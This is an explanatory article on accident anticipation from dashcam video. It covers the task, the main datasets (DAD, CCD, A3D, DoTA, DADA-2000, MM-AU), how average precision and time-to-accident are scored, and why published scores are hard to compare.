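# Accident anticipation from dashcam video: the benchmarks and how they score early prediction

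## What does it mean to anticipate an accident from dashcam video?

Accident anticipation is a computer vision task. A program receives footage from a dashcam, a small camera that films the road from inside a car, and has to predict an accident before it happens, using only the frames so far. Engineers hope to use such predictions to warn drivers or to make automated cars brake sooner.

The task took its current form in 2016 with *Anticipating Accidents in Dashcam Videos*, by Chan, Chen and colleagues. They collected crash videos that drivers in Taiwan had posted online, trained a neural network on them and defined how to score its predictions. Researchers now call the collection DAD. The survey *Vision-Based Traffic Accident Detection and Anticipation* (Fang, Qiao and colleagues, 2023) credits this work as the first to apply deep learning to the problem in dashcam video, and traces most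 later systems that model interactions between road users back to it.

### The task, frame by frame

Chan and colleagues cut their videos into clips of 100 frames, or five seconds at 20 frames per second. Positive clips contain an accident in the last ten frames, and negative clips contain no accident. The researchers marked the frame y at which the accident starts in each positive clip and set y to infinity for negative clips, which lets the same formulas cover both cases.

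The model receives the frames in order. After each frame t, it outputs a score between 0 and 1 for the risk of a coming accident, using only the video up to that frame. The researchers choose a threshold, and the system raises an alarm at the first frame where the score reaches it. In a positive clip, the alarm is correct if it comes before the accident frame y, and the time between the alarm and frame y is the time-to-accident (TTA).

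In an invented clip, a car drives down a crowded street while a motorbike waits at the mouth of a side road. The risk score rises from 0.05 at frame 1 to 0.2 at frame 30, as the motorbike edges forward, then to 0.5 at frame 55 and 0.85 by frame 90. The collision starts at frame 91. With a threshold of 0.5, the value Chan and colleagues drew in their example clips, the alarm comes at frame 55, which is 36 frames or 1.8 seconds before the crash. That result would stand even if the score fell to 0.1 at frame 56, because a single frame at the threshold is enough. With a threshold of 0.9, there would be no alarm by frame 90, and the clip would count as a miss even if the score rose to 0.99 at the moment of impact.

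The scoring doesn't require a risk score of 0.5 to mean an even chance of a crash, although the score looks like a probability and papers often call it one. The result depends only on which clips reach the threshold and when. The same rule appears ten years later in *VAGNet* (2026) and *RiskProp* (2026), two anticipation models.

### Counting right and wrong alarms

A positive clip counts as a true positive if the system raises an alarm before the accident starts, and as a false negative if it doesn't. A negative clip counts as a false positive if the system raises an alarm, and as a true negative if it doesn't.

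Chan and colleagues tested their systems on 466 clips. At the threshold where their best system caught 80% of the accidents, 56.14% of its alarms were correct, and the alarms came an average of 1.86 seconds before the accident. Those percentages give the following counts, rounded to the nearest clip.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive clips | 132 (true positives) | 33 (false negatives) | 165 |
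| Negative clips | 103 (false positives) | 198 (true negatives) | 301 |
| Total | 235 | 231 | 466 |

Recall is the share of accidents that the system caught (132 of 165, or 80%). Precision is the share of alarms that were right (132 of 235, or 56%). The false alarm rate is the share of accident-free clips in which the system raised an alarm (103 of 301, or 34%). A driver would probably notice the false alarms first, since they occur in about one of every three five-second clips without an accident.

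Unlike the other two measures, precision depends on the mix of positive and negative clips. If the researchers had tested the same system on twice as many negative clips of the same kind, recall and the false alarm rate would have stayed the same, but the false positives would have doubled to 206 and precision would have dropped to 39%.

The counts above also come from a single threshold. To judge a model across all thresholds, researchers vary the threshold from high to low and plot recall against the false alarm rate, which gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The curve starts at the bottom left, where the system never raises an alarm, and ends at the top right, where it raises one in every clip. Random scores follow the diagonal between those corners. The system in the table has a false alarm rate of 34% and a recall of 80%, which puts it well above the diagonal but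 well short of the top left corner, where a perfect system would catch every accident without a false alarm. The area under the curve is 0.5 for random scores and 1 for perfect ones.

How much of that curve matters is debatable. Zhao, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Accident Anticipation via Temporal Occurrence Prediction*, count only the part where the false alarm rate is at most 10%, arguing that drivers would not tolerate a higher rate. Many papers instead report average precision, which summarizes the precision-recall curve in one number.

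### What sets it apart from detection and from time-to-collision

Accident detection is a related task that involves finding when an accident takes place, and often where in the picture. A detector may use the frames that show the crash. According to Fang and colleagues, the accident often fills only one or two seconds of video, but in that time the vehicles abruptly change shape, position and course. One type of detector in their survey forecasts where each road user will be about half a second later and reports an accident when successive forecasts for the same moment vary widely. An anticipation model has to raise its alarm before most of that evidence exists, and Fang and colleagues consider anticipation harder because the future is uncertain.

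When the test videos show crashes, a model that merely recognises a crash can look like one that predicts it. Zhou (2026), in *Investigating Spatiotemporal Redundancy in Video Transformer for Collision Anticipation*, argues that most public dashcam datasets serve to recognise or locate an accident that is already visible, and gives DAD as an example. DAD seems a slightly unfair example, since Chan and colleagues let the model use only the first 90 frames of each clip.

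Time-to-collision (TTC) is a different quantity from time-to-accident, despite the name. It comes from a division:

TTC = distance to the vehicle ahead ÷ (own speed − speed of the vehicle ahead)

Euro NCAP, the European car-safety testing programme, defines time to collision (TTC) as the time left before impact if both parties keep their present speeds. *PAVE* (2025), a dataset for evaluating production autonomous vehicles, sets TTC to infinity when the car is not closing on the one ahead. The US regulation *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, in the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), starts its test against a stationary vehicle at a TTC of five seconds, which is 111 metres for a car travelling at 80 km/h.

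TTC needs no training data, and anyone can check the calculation. Its weakness is that it assumes constant speed. In another test in the eCFR standard, two cars travel at 80 km/h, between 12 and 40 metres apart, until the one in front brakes hard. Just before it brakes, the TTC is infinite, although few people would call a 12-metre gap at that speed safe. Wang, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Observe Before You Alert*, accept that such measures work well for following another car or changing lanes, but object that engineers have to set the warning thresholds by hand, and that these may not work for other kinds of encounter, different road layouts or bad weather.

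A plain dashcam also doesn't measure distance or speed. Bao, Yu and Kong (2020) point out in *Uncertainty-based Traffic Accident Anticipation with Spatio-Temporal Relational Learning* that two vehicles that nearly touch in the image may be far apart on the road. An anticipation model therefore learns from examples which patterns of movement tend to come before a crash, and it outputs a risk score rather than an estimate in seconds. Researchers calculate the TTA afterwards by comparing the frame of the alarm with the frame in which the accident started. The model by Zhao and colleagues is a partial exception because it gives a separate score to each of a series of future moments, from 0.1 to 2 seconds ahead, and raises an alarm if any score passes the threshold.

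### How the models work

The 2016 model first uses an object detector, Faster R-CNN, to draw boxes around fewer than twenty candidate road users in each frame. An image network called VGG then turns each box, and the frame as a whole, into a list of 4,096 numbers describing its appearance. These lists go into a recurrent network, which carries a memory from one frame to the next. At each frame, the recurrent network weights the boxes, so that a motorbike about to cross can count for more than a parked van, and computes the risk score from its updated memory. The best system in the paper averaged this score with one from a second model that used motion in the video.

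Training such a model requires a target score for each frame, and the right target is not obvious. Researchers usually label every frame of a positive clip as positive, including those from several seconds before the crash, when the road may look calm, and give errors on early frames less weight. In the version Bao and colleagues use, an error one second before the accident has 37% of the weight of an error at the accident itself, and an error three seconds before has 5%. Zhao and colleagues attribute many false alarms to these labels, because a model that has learned to score calm frames as dangerous will do so in safe driving too.

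Bao and colleagues kept the detector and the recurrent network but added a graph that links every road user in the frame to every other, with stronger links between those that are close together in the image. They reasoned that an accident is usually visible in how vehicles move relative to one another. They also had the model estimate the uncertainty of each score.

Several of the newest systems drop the object detector and use a video transformer, a large network that cuts a short stretch of video into small blocks and computes how each block relates to all the others. The one that Zhou studied divides 16 frames into 1,568 blocks. Developers start with a transformer that others have trained on general video, add a small scoring network and train the combination on driving clips. *Progressive Risk Estimation for Accident Anticipation* (Hicsonmez, Çakar and colleagues, 2026) slides a window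 of five frames, or half a second, along the video and computes a new score at each position. *Beyond the Beep* (Goldshmidt, Scott and colleagues, 2026), from the dashcam company Nexar, uses a two-second window. The window replaces the recurrent network's memory, so anything that happened before it doesn't affect the score. Because size is a concern if the model is to run inside a car, the Nexar team also trained a version with 22 million parameters, compared with 300 million in the full model. The smaller version processes a window in 2.8 milliseconds.

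### Earlier alarms and more false ones

The alarm can go to a person or to a machine. Wang and colleagues want to warn drivers, who might brake, steer or take back control from an assisted-driving system, and who will stop trusting warnings that interrupt them needlessly. Bao and colleagues have in mind a self-driving system, which could use even a few seconds' notice to take emergency action. A driver needs some of the warning time to react. In the US braking tests that include a driver's response, the brake is pressed one second after the warning. Subtracting that second from the 1.86 seconds that Chan and colleagues reported leaves 0.86 seconds for the car to slow down.

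So there is good reason to want earlier alarms, and the simplest way to get them is to lower the threshold, which can never delay an alarm. In the invented clip with the motorbike, lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.2 moves the alarm from frame 55 to frame 30 and increases the lead from 1.8 seconds to just over 3. But the new threshold applies to every other clip too, where it can add false alarms and never remove them. Suppose that in an uneventful clip a scooter squeezes past the car and the score peaks at 0.35. The lower threshold changes that clip from a true negative to a false positive.

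With its threshold set to zero, a system raises an alarm at the first frame of every clip, even if it has learned nothing about traffic. On the DAD test set, it would catch all 165 accidents, each about 4.5 seconds ahead. Its precision would be 35%, because 35% of the clips in the set contain an accident.

Wang and colleagues try to ease the conflict by letting their system "observe" as well as stay silent or raise an alarm. When it observes, it holds back an uncertain warning and samples the next frames differently to gather more evidence. This should spare the driver some false alarms, but when a warning does follow, it arrives later.

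The same conflict appears between models. Two of the simpler models that Chan and colleagues tested, which used only motion in the video, warned earlier on average than their best system but were much less precise. The researchers attributed the earlier warnings to a much higher rate of false alarms.

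## What do DAD, CCD and the other datasets contain?

Whether a recall of 80% with 1.86 seconds' notice is a good result depends on the clips. Crashes are too rare for researchers to film many themselves, so they use videos that other people put online. They then choose the videos, cut them and mark where each accident begins. Most anticipation papers test on DAD or CCD, whose makers did this in rather different ways. Four other collections, A3D, DADA-2000, DoTA and CAP-DATA (later MM-AU), hold more footage of accidents but no separate videos of normal driving.

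### DAD

According to Chan and colleagues, almost all new cars in Taiwan had a dashcam by 2016, mainly so drivers could show who was to blame for a crash. The researchers searched video-sharing sites for accident videos with an address or GPS position, and downloaded 678 from six large cities. They marked the time of each accident by hand and drew boxes around the road users.

They used 58 of the videos only to train the object detector. They cut five-second clips from the other 620 videos: 620 positive clips, each with the accident in its last ten frames, and 1,130 negative ones. In total, DAD contains less than two and a half hours of video. They randomly assigned 1,284 clips (455 positive and 829 negative) to the training set and the other 466 to the test set.

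In 42.6% of DAD's accidents a motorbike hits a car, in 19.7% a car hits another car, and in 15.6% a motorbike hits another motorbike. Other types make up about 20%. Chan and colleagues call this mix diverse, but motorbikes are involved in at least 58% of the accidents. Yao, Xu and colleagues (2019) tested an accident detector on the same clips in *Unsupervised Traffic Accident Detection in First-Person Videos*, and the clips seemed to them to lean towards accidents with bikes. They also found footage from cameras on cyclists' heads, which shakes and points in odd directions. Chan and colleagues point out that the Taiwanese streets in DAD are more crowded and have more confusing signs than the German ones in KITTI, a well-known driving dataset. A model trained on DAD has learned mostly from dense city traffic, which may not help it much on a motorway.

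DAD's negative clips come from the same 620 videos as its crashes. This is a strength, because the two groups share cameras and streets, and a model can't separate them by picture quality alone. But it may also cause a problem with the split, which Chan and colleagues describe only as random. There are almost two negative clips per video, and if they assigned clips one by one, a quiet stretch of a drive could be in the training set and the rest of that drive in the test set. A model that recognised the street would do better on a second quiet clip from that drive but worse on the crash, so it is hard to say whether scores would rise or fall.

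### CCD

Bao and colleagues released the Car Crash Dataset (CCD) in 2020 alongside their graph-based model. Annotators marked the moment of each crash in videos from YouTube. The researchers then cut 1,500 five-second positive clips, placing the crash at a random point in the last two seconds of each. The 3,000 negative clips show normal driving and come from BDD100K, a large collection of dashcam videos that other researchers made for different purposes.

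CCD contains 6.25 hours of video, split into 50-frame clips at 10 frames per second. The training set has 3,600 clips and the test set has 900. *Domain-Enhanced Dual-Branch Model for Efficient and Interpretable Accident Anticipation* (Guan, Liao and colleagues, 2025) reports 1,200 positive and 2,400 negative clips for training, and 300 positive and 600 negative clips for testing.

The labels cover much more than DAD's. For each crash, the annotators recorded the time of day (day or night), the weather (good, rainy or snowy), and whether the accident was ego-involved, meaning that it involved the car carrying the camera. They also drew boxes around the participants, tracked them from frame to frame, and listed possible reasons for the accident.

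Researchers can use these labels to score a model separately on crashes at night, for example, but the groups are small. Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Cognitive Accident Prediction in Driving Scenes*, counted conditions in 1,381 of CCD's crash videos and found 134 at night, 61 in rain and 14 in snow. The test set has a fifth of the crashes, so if it were drawn at random it would contain about 27 night crashes, 12 in rain and 3 in snow. One more or one fewer correct alarm would then change recall on snow crashes by a third. Guan and colleagues, who call CCD's labels coarse, used a vision-language model to re-sort the videos by traffic scene, lighting and road surface, then checked the results by hand.

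A bigger weakness of CCD is that its crash clips come from YouTube uploads, while its normal clips come from a single research collection, BDD100K. The two sources may differ in image quality, camera type or scenery, so a model could learn to tell them apart without learning anything about traffic. This may partly explain why scores on CCD are so close to perfect.

Whether BDD100K clips are "normal", meaning free of accidents, also depends on how they were selected. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *When, Where, and What?*, mention another team that extracted 803 collision videos from the dataset.

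### The larger accident collections

For A3D (AnAn Accident Detection), Yao and colleagues took 1,500 clips from a single YouTube channel of East Asian dashcam footage. The clips last between 2.3 and 20.8 seconds and cover 18 types of accident. The researchers didn't need negatives because their detector was the forecasting type described earlier, which learns only from normal driving. They trained it on 230 videos of junctions around San Francisco from another dataset and kept A3D for testing.

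DoTA (Detection of Traffic Anomaly) has the same lead author and is about three times as large. Yao and colleagues collected more than 6,000 clips from YouTube and discarded those in which the accident wasn't visible or the camera fell off the windscreen, which left 4,677. According to *A Memory-Augmented Multi-Task Collaborative Framework for Unsupervised Traffic Accident Detection* (2023), most of the clips come from two channels that publish accidents to educate drivers. The choice of channels and the filtering probably both favour crashes that are easy to follow.

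Each DoTA video has a normal part, an anomalous part and an aftermath, and annotators drew boxes around the road users involved for as long as the anomaly lasted. They sorted the accidents into nine categories, each divided by whether the camera car is involved. The standard split is 3,275 videos for training and 1,402 for testing, and all contain an accident.

*DADA-2000* (Fang, Yan and colleagues, 2019) investigates whether a driver's gaze can help predict accidents. The dataset contains 2,000 videos from sites such as YouTube, Youku and Bilibili, covering 54 kinds of accident and totalling 6.1 hours. Twenty volunteers with at least three years' driving experience watched clips in a dimly lit laboratory while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. At least five volunteers watched each clip, and each saw it twice, first without instructions and then after being told to find the object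 that was going to crash. Their gazes converged once that object appeared, which made the recordings useful as an extra training signal.

Fang and colleagues built CAP-DATA, the largest collection, from CCD, A3D, DoTA and their own DADA-2000, and added videos from YouTube, Bilibili and Tencent. It has 11,727 accident videos and about 2.19 million frames, with labels for weather, light, road type and 58 accident categories. Short sentences describe what is visible before the accident, what happens, why, and how somebody could have prevented it. Like CCD, it mostly shows driving in good conditions, with 86% of the videos in sunny weather and 89% in daylight.

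The collection reappeared as MM-AU in *Abductive Ego-View Accident Video Understanding for Safe Driving Perception*, where Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) added 2.23 million boxes around road users and a multiple-choice task in which a model picks the reason for each accident from five options. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) gives the predefined split as 8,815 training and 1,022 validation videos, which leaves 1,890, presumably for testing.

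| Dataset | Accident videos | Negatives | Source | Form | What the start label marks | Training / test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAD | 620 | 1,130 clips from the same videos | Video-sharing sites (Taiwan) | 5 s at 20 frames/s; accident in last 10 frames | The accident itself | 1,284 / 466 |
| CCD | 1,500 | 3,000 clips from BDD100K | YouTube | 5 s at 10 frames/s; random start in last 2 s | The crash itself | 3,600 / 900 |
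| A3D | 1,500 | None | One YouTube channel (East Asia) | 2.3 to 20.8 s at 10 frames/s | Accident is inevitable | Varies by paper |
| DADA-2000 | 2,000 | None | YouTube, Youku, Bilibili and others | About 11 s on average at 30 frames/s | Half of the crashing object is in view | Varies by paper |
| DoTA | 4,677 | None | YouTube | About 16 s on average at 10 frames/s | Accident is inevitable | 3,275 / 1,402 |
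| CAP-DATA / MM-AU | 11,727 | None | CCD, A3D, DoTA, DADA-2000 and video sites | 187 frames on average | Object in view (CAP-DATA) or accident inevitable (MM-AU); also the collision | 8,815 / 1,022 validation (MM-AU) |

MM-AU shares videos with CCD and DoTA, so its training data may include clips from their test sets. Anyone who trains on MM-AU and tests on one of these smaller datasets has to remove the duplicates first.

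### One name, several test sets

A3D has no negative clips, so researchers have had to adapt it for anticipation, and they have done so in different ways. Bao and colleagues kept only the 587 videos in which the camera car is not involved in the accident. They converted each to 100 frames at 20 frames per second, with the accident starting 20 frames before the end, and used 80% for training and 20% for testing. Guan and colleagues describe A3D as 1,500 clips with the same 80/20 split, and say that the negatives come from the accident-free parts of the accident videos. *Predict and Resist* (Liu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) lists 1,087 accident clips and 114 normal ones.

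In the version of A3D that Liu and colleagues list, 91% of the clips contain an accident. A system that raised an alarm in every clip would reach a precision of 91%, compared with 35% on DAD. If their test set has the same mix, a score in the nineties on A3D shows little about a system unless the reader knows how many clips had no accident.

Liu and colleagues nevertheless report the same A3D scores as Guan and colleagues for six earlier models. The two teams may have used the same clips and described them differently, or taken the scores from older papers. Readers can't tell which from the descriptions, so they can't be sure that the models in either table were all tested on the same clips.

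Papers also disagree about the sizes of the datasets. The DADA-2000 paper gives A3D 208,166 frames, whereas the A3D paper reports 128,175. The difference is exactly the 79,991 frames of normal driving that the A3D paper borrows from the San Francisco dataset for training. The CAP-DATA paper's counts are harder to explain. It lists 3,757 clips for A3D and 5,586 for DoTA, far more than the original papers report, and 1,381 for CCD, which is fewer. It also reports testing on 900 accident videos from CCD, "similar to the setting of CCD", although only 300 of the 900 clips in CCD's test set show accidents.

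### Where does an accident begin?

The datasets mark the start of the accident at quite different points, and moving that label changes the TTA even if the alarm is raised at the same time.

CCD's annotators marked the time of the crash. DAD labels the time when the accident occurs, which later papers such as *Physical Depth-aware Early Accident Anticipation* (2025) place at the 90th frame. For A3D, three annotators had to agree on the point at which the accident became inevitable. DoTA's annotators also marked the point of inevitability, and the researchers averaged three annotators' times for each video. However, Yao and colleagues write in the DoTA paper that A3D marks the start of the accident at the crash, which contradicts the A3D paper.

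DADA-2000 starts its accident window much earlier, when half of the object that will later crash has come into view, whether or not it is doing anything unusual. The window lasts 66 frames on average, or 2.2 seconds, and Fang and colleagues observed that most crashes happen in its last third. In a window of average length, that is at least 1.5 seconds after the window starts. Yao and colleagues object that this start can be too early, since road users are often visible for a while before they behave abnormally.

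The motorbike clip from the previous section shows how much this matters. With the alarm at frame 55 and the collision at frame 91, the TTA was 1.8 seconds. If annotators judged the accident inevitable from frame 75, when the motorbike has pulled out and nobody can stop in time, the same alarm would have a TTA of one second. Under the DADA-2000 rule, the accident window opens at frame 1 because the waiting motorbike is already in view, so the alarm comes 2.7 seconds too late and the clip counts as a miss.

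The best rule depends on the purpose. A collision is easy to see, and two annotators will usually agree on it to within a few frames. Deciding when an accident became inevitable takes judgement, and Yao and colleagues concede that start and end times are subjective, so they averaged several people's answers. Still, the moment of inevitability is closer to what a driver needs to know, because a later warning might soften the impact but can't prevent the accident. A TTA measured to the collision includes the time when prevention is no longer possible. The DADA-2000 label was meant for studying whether drivers notice the object once it appears, and it seems a poor basis for timing warnings.

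CAP-DATA has separate labels for the start of the accident window, the collision and the end of the window, which should let researchers report more than one TTA. Fang and colleagues measure TTA relative to the start of the window, which they describe as the moment the crashing object comes into view. The MM-AU paper instead says that five volunteers labelled the windows by DoTA's criteria. Since the two papers describe collections of the same size and largely the same origin, it is unclear which definition a model trained on them has learned. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (Huang, Berrio and colleagues, 2025) lists inconsistent annotation among the recurring faults of the 78 road-scene datasets it surveys.

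### Trimmed clips and a known ending

Cutting every clip to five seconds keeps the scoring simple, because each positive clip contains one accident and any alarm before it counts as correct. It also limits how early an alarm can be. The longest possible TTA is about 4.5 seconds in every DAD clip and between three and five seconds in CCD, depending on when the crash occurs in the clip.

Fang and colleagues complain that trimming gives models a "misleading prior", because the accident always comes at the end of the clip. They don't spell out how a model would exploit this, but the training method described earlier suggests one way. Imagine a network that ignores the picture and only counts frames. In DAD's training set there are 455 positive and 829 negative clips, and with the weighting that Bao and colleagues use, an error on a positive clip s seconds before the accident counts e^(−s) times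 as much as one at the accident. The score that keeps the network's training error lowest is then

score = 455e^(−s) ÷ (455e^(−s) + 829)

This score is 0.6% at the first frame, 17% one second before the accident and 35% at the accident. It rises equally in clips with and without an accident. Counting frames therefore doesn't help to tell the two apart, but it can make a score curve look like a response to growing danger in the traffic. The camera in a moving car runs continuously, so there is no first frame to count from.

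A recurrent network could learn to count in this way, but the newer sliding-window models have much less chance to. CCD's random starting point weakens the effect but doesn't remove it, because no crash in CCD begins in the first three seconds.

Untrimmed videos avoid the fixed ending, but researchers still have to cut clips from them to train and test a model. Negative clips are scarce because in many CAP-DATA videos the accident window has already started at the first frame, leaving no normal driving to cut. When Fang and colleagues tested predictions five seconds ahead, they had 1,281 positive clips and 136 negative ones. At two seconds ahead they had 4,775 and 2,469, so the share of positives fell from 90% to 66% simply because shorter clips were easier to find.

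Negative clips taken from accident videos can also share many frames with positive clips, as Fang and colleagues note of the smaller of their two training sets. A negative clip may end just before the labelled window begins, with the accident a few seconds away. If a model raises an alarm there, it counts as a false alarm, even though the warning could be useful. Taking negatives from another collection, as CCD does, makes this much less likely but reintroduces the difference in sources between positives and negatives.

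About a third of the clips in DAD and CCD contain an accident. This gives a model plenty of accidents to train on, but it doesn't reflect how often people crash. If real traffic had DAD's mix of clips, a dashcam would record an accident about every 14 seconds.

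## How are correct predictions scored, and what have models achieved?

Most papers on accident anticipation first report average precision (AP), the area under the precision-recall curve. Published AP scores range from 41% to 91% on DAD, and almost all are above 98% on CCD. These scores are hard to compare because AP depends on how many of the test clips contain accidents, and the same model can score 54% or 72% on the same clips depending on when its developers stopped training it.

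### From risk scores to average precision

At each threshold, Chan and colleagues count a clip as a predicted accident if the risk score of any single frame exceeds the threshold. Calculating AP therefore means ranking the clips by their highest risk scores. In positive clips, only frames before the accident count.

For example, a test set might have six clips, three with accidents (A, C and D) and three without (B, E and F). As the threshold falls from 1, the model raises an alarm for one more clip at a time.

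| Threshold | Clip that joins | Accident? | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | A | Yes | 1/3 | 1/1 |
| 0.80 | B | No | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 0.70 | C | Yes | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 0.55 | D | Yes | 3/3 | 3/4 |
| 0.40 | E | No | 3/3 | 3/5 |
| 0.15 | F | No | 3/3 | 3/6 |

Recall goes up only when a clip with an accident joins, and each of the three adds a third. The area under the curve therefore consists of three strips of equal width, each as high as the precision at that step:

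AP = (1/1 + 2/3 + 3/4) ÷ 3 = 0.81

Clip B accounts for all 19 missing points because it has no accident but has a higher peak than C and D. Clips E and F don't lower the score because the model has already detected every accident by the time they are included.

AP depends only on how the risk scores rank the clips, so halving every score would leave it unchanged. It also doesn't measure how early a prediction comes. On DAD, a model that first predicts the accident in the last frame before it happens, a twentieth of a second ahead, gets as much credit as one that predicts it four seconds ahead. Papers therefore report earliness separately.

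AP averages over the whole curve, so the model with the higher AP can still be worse at the threshold somebody would actually choose. *A Dynamic Spatial-temporal Attention Network for Early Anticipation of Traffic Accidents* (Karim, Li and colleagues, 2021) compares two versions of its own network on DAD, one with an AP of 72.3% and the other with 68.6%. When both caught 80% of the accidents, the version with the higher AP had a precision of 46.6%, against 53.1% for the other. On DAD's 301 negative test clips, that means about 151 false alarms rather than 117. The 2016 system had about 103 at the same recall.

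Bao and colleagues instead describe scoring each frame separately, with every frame of a positive clip labelled positive. In the invented motorbike clip, the risk score reaches 0.5 at frame 55 and the collision starts at frame 91. The model has predicted the accident correctly if the clip is scored as a whole, but scoring by frame gives it 36 correct frames and 54 missed ones, a recall of 40%. The frame-based method penalises the model for low scores from a time when little was happening.

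Bao and colleagues also write that they follow the 2016 definition, so perhaps only the wording differs. Karim and colleagues count videos. *Real-time Accident Anticipation for Autonomous Driving Through Monocular Depth-Enhanced 3D Modeling* (Liao, Li and colleagues, 2024) does too, classifying a whole video as positive once a frame reaches the threshold. But *VAGNet* again describes classifying frames. Scoring programs written from these descriptions could produce different AP values from identical risk scores.

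### The score for always raising the alarm

A system that raises the alarm in every clip has a precision equal to the base rate, the share of test clips that contain an accident. A model that gives every clip the same risk score has only this point on its precision-recall curve, so its AP also equals the base rate. The base rate is 35.4% on DAD's test set (165 of 466 clips) and 33.3% on CCD's (300 of 900). Random scores would give about the same AP on average.

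An experiment by Liu and colleagues shows this floor. They removed parts of their model one by one and tested what remained on CCD. Without the part of the training objective that compares risk scores with the accident labels, AP dropped from 99.8% to 33.3%. That is exactly CCD's base rate, which means the model could no longer tell accident clips from the others. Liu and colleagues cite the drop as evidence of how important that part is.

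The mix of clips also affects the scores of models that do work. If each of the three negative clips in the example were matched by another negative clip with the same peak score, precision at the three steps would be 100%, 50% and 60%. AP would fall from 81% to 70% with no change in the model.

Scores from different datasets therefore have different floors. A3D has the highest, at 90.5% in the version that Liu and colleagues use, if its test set has the same mix as the whole dataset. *LATTE* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, 2025) reports 92.46% on that version, only two points above the floor. Liu and colleagues report 95.7%, which is higher than any score on DAD but covers only about 55% of the distance from the floor to a perfect score. An AP of 71% on DAD would cover the same share.

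Researchers can misread their own results if they overlook the floor. Liu and colleagues train their model with rewards for correct decisions and penalties for wrong ones. When they made the penalties ten times larger, AP on A3D fell to 91.2%, within a point of the floor, and the model raised its alarms earlier than any other version they tried. This looks more like a model that raises the alarm for nearly everything than one that has become overly cautious, as they concluded it had.

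*VAGNet* uses equal numbers of positive and negative clips for two of its datasets, partly to keep class imbalance from inflating AP. This is a clear improvement on a set like A3D, but the scores still aren't comparable with those on DAD, because random guessing gets an AP of about 50% on a balanced set.

### Ten years of scores on DAD

Chan and colleagues tested 14 variants of their system, with AP between 41.08% and 74.35%. The best single model reached 73.53% using only the appearance of the scene and the road users in it. Averaging its risk scores with those of a motion-based model added less than one percentage point. Letting the network weight the road users in each frame made a much bigger difference, since AP was 52.51% when it gave them all equal weight.

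A recent paper that mentions this method will probably give a much lower figure for it. The table shows the results developers reported for their own systems on DAD and the results other researchers later gave for the same systems. The methods from 2016, 2020 and 2021 are usually called DSA, UString and DSTA.

| System | Year | Developers' own AP | AP in later papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSA, Chan and colleagues | 2016 | 74.35% | 48.1% |
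| UString, Bao and colleagues | 2020 | 72.22% or 53.7% | 68.4%, 68.3% or 53.7% |
| DSTA, Karim and colleagues | 2021 | 72.34% or 56.1% | 66.7%, 56.1% or 52.9% |
| LATTE, Zhang and colleagues | 2025 | 89.74% | 89.7% |
| Liu and colleagues | 2026 | 91.2% | |

Bao and colleagues took the 2016 method's 48.1% score on DAD from an earlier paper, by either Zeng and colleagues (2017) or Suzuki and colleagues (2018), rather than running the method themselves. Karim and colleagues copied the score in turn, and it also appears in the tables of Zhang and colleagues and of Liu and colleagues. Two of the 2016 authors also worked on the 2017 paper, so the score may come from a rerun by people who knew the method well. None of the later papers explains why it is 26 points below the original.

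The developers' own best figures suggest that AP on DAD hardly changed from 2016 to 2024, then jumped by 15 points in 2025. UString and DSTA both scored slightly below the 2016 system. Karim and colleagues then combined DSTA with a modified UString and got 74.1%, still a fraction below it. The highest score that Zhang and colleagues list for any rival, including several from 2023 and 2024, is 70.86%. With the copied figure, AP would instead appear to have risen steadily from 48% in 2016 to 91% in 2026.

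### Why one model has several scores

A network in training goes through the same clips many times, and each pass is called an epoch. Developers can save a copy of the network, or checkpoint, after every epoch and choose later which to report. Bao and colleagues trained UString for 70 epochs. The last checkpoint had an AP of 53.7% on DAD, and the highest AP of any checkpoint was 72.22%.

They used the last checkpoint in their comparison with other methods, "for fair comparison", which suggests they believed the older figures also came from the end of training. If so, the choice of checkpoint might explain most of the gap between 48.1% and 74.35%. This is a guess, but scores within a single training run differed by 18.5 points, so the effect can be large enough.

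Luck in the test set can't explain a gap of that size. Karim and colleagues plotted the checkpoints of DSTA and found a trade-off between early alarms and precision. The checkpoint with the earliest alarms had an AP of 53.7%, and the most precise one had 72.3%. They attribute the trade-off to the way training weights errors in the seconds before an accident, which encourages early alarms. Bao and colleagues add that a model with early alarms and a low AP may have overfitted to the accident clips, so that it predicts an accident whatever the video shows.

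Different input features don't explain these gaps either. For DAD, the UString and DSTA teams both used the numerical descriptions of frames and road users that Chan and colleagues had released, so their models had essentially the same input as the original appearance model.

Another problem with reporting the best checkpoint is how researchers choose it. Machine learning researchers usually make such choices on a third group of clips, the validation set, and use the test set only once, at the end. Bao and colleagues and Karim and colleagues describe only a training set and a test set. They presumably picked their best checkpoints by AP on the test clips, which makes the reported scores somewhat too high. Karim and colleagues state openly that they used the test set for one such choice. To combine two models, they tried different pairs of thresholds on the test set and kept the pair that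 performed best, which gave their 74.1%.

Choosing the best of 60 or 70 checkpoints on DAD's test set probably biases the reported score upward by a few points, because it favours checkpoints that happen to suit those particular videos. The set has only 165 accidents, and a recall of 80% would typically change by about three points with a different 165 from the same source.

Reruns of published methods show similar uncertainty. When Karim and colleagues retrained UString with its public code, their best AP was 68.3%, four points below the published figure. *VAGNet* includes a rerun of AAT-DA, whose code isn't public, that came within about a point of the original (63% against 64%). Given these differences, a lead of two or three points over a figure from somebody else's paper is weak evidence that one model is better.

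Mixing the two kinds of score can be more misleading. Zhang and colleagues report an AP of 53.7% for UString in one table and 68.4% in another, which lists each model's highest AP. LATTE has 89.74% in both, so its lead over UString is 36 points in the first table and 21 in the second. Liu and colleagues list only the 53.7% figure for UString. They also reverse the credits for UString and DSTA, attributing UString to Karim and colleagues and DSTA to Bao and colleagues, and give DSTA an AP of 52.9%, a figure that doesn't appear in its developers' comparison.

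### The jump to 90%

LATTE and the 2026 model score far higher than even the best earlier results. LATTE is a small network of 3.12 million parameters, designed to run on the limited hardware in a car. The 2026 model, by Liu and colleagues, cleans up noisy image features and then learns by trial and error when to raise an alarm. The two models differ in design but share several authors, and their scores on DAD are within two points of each other.

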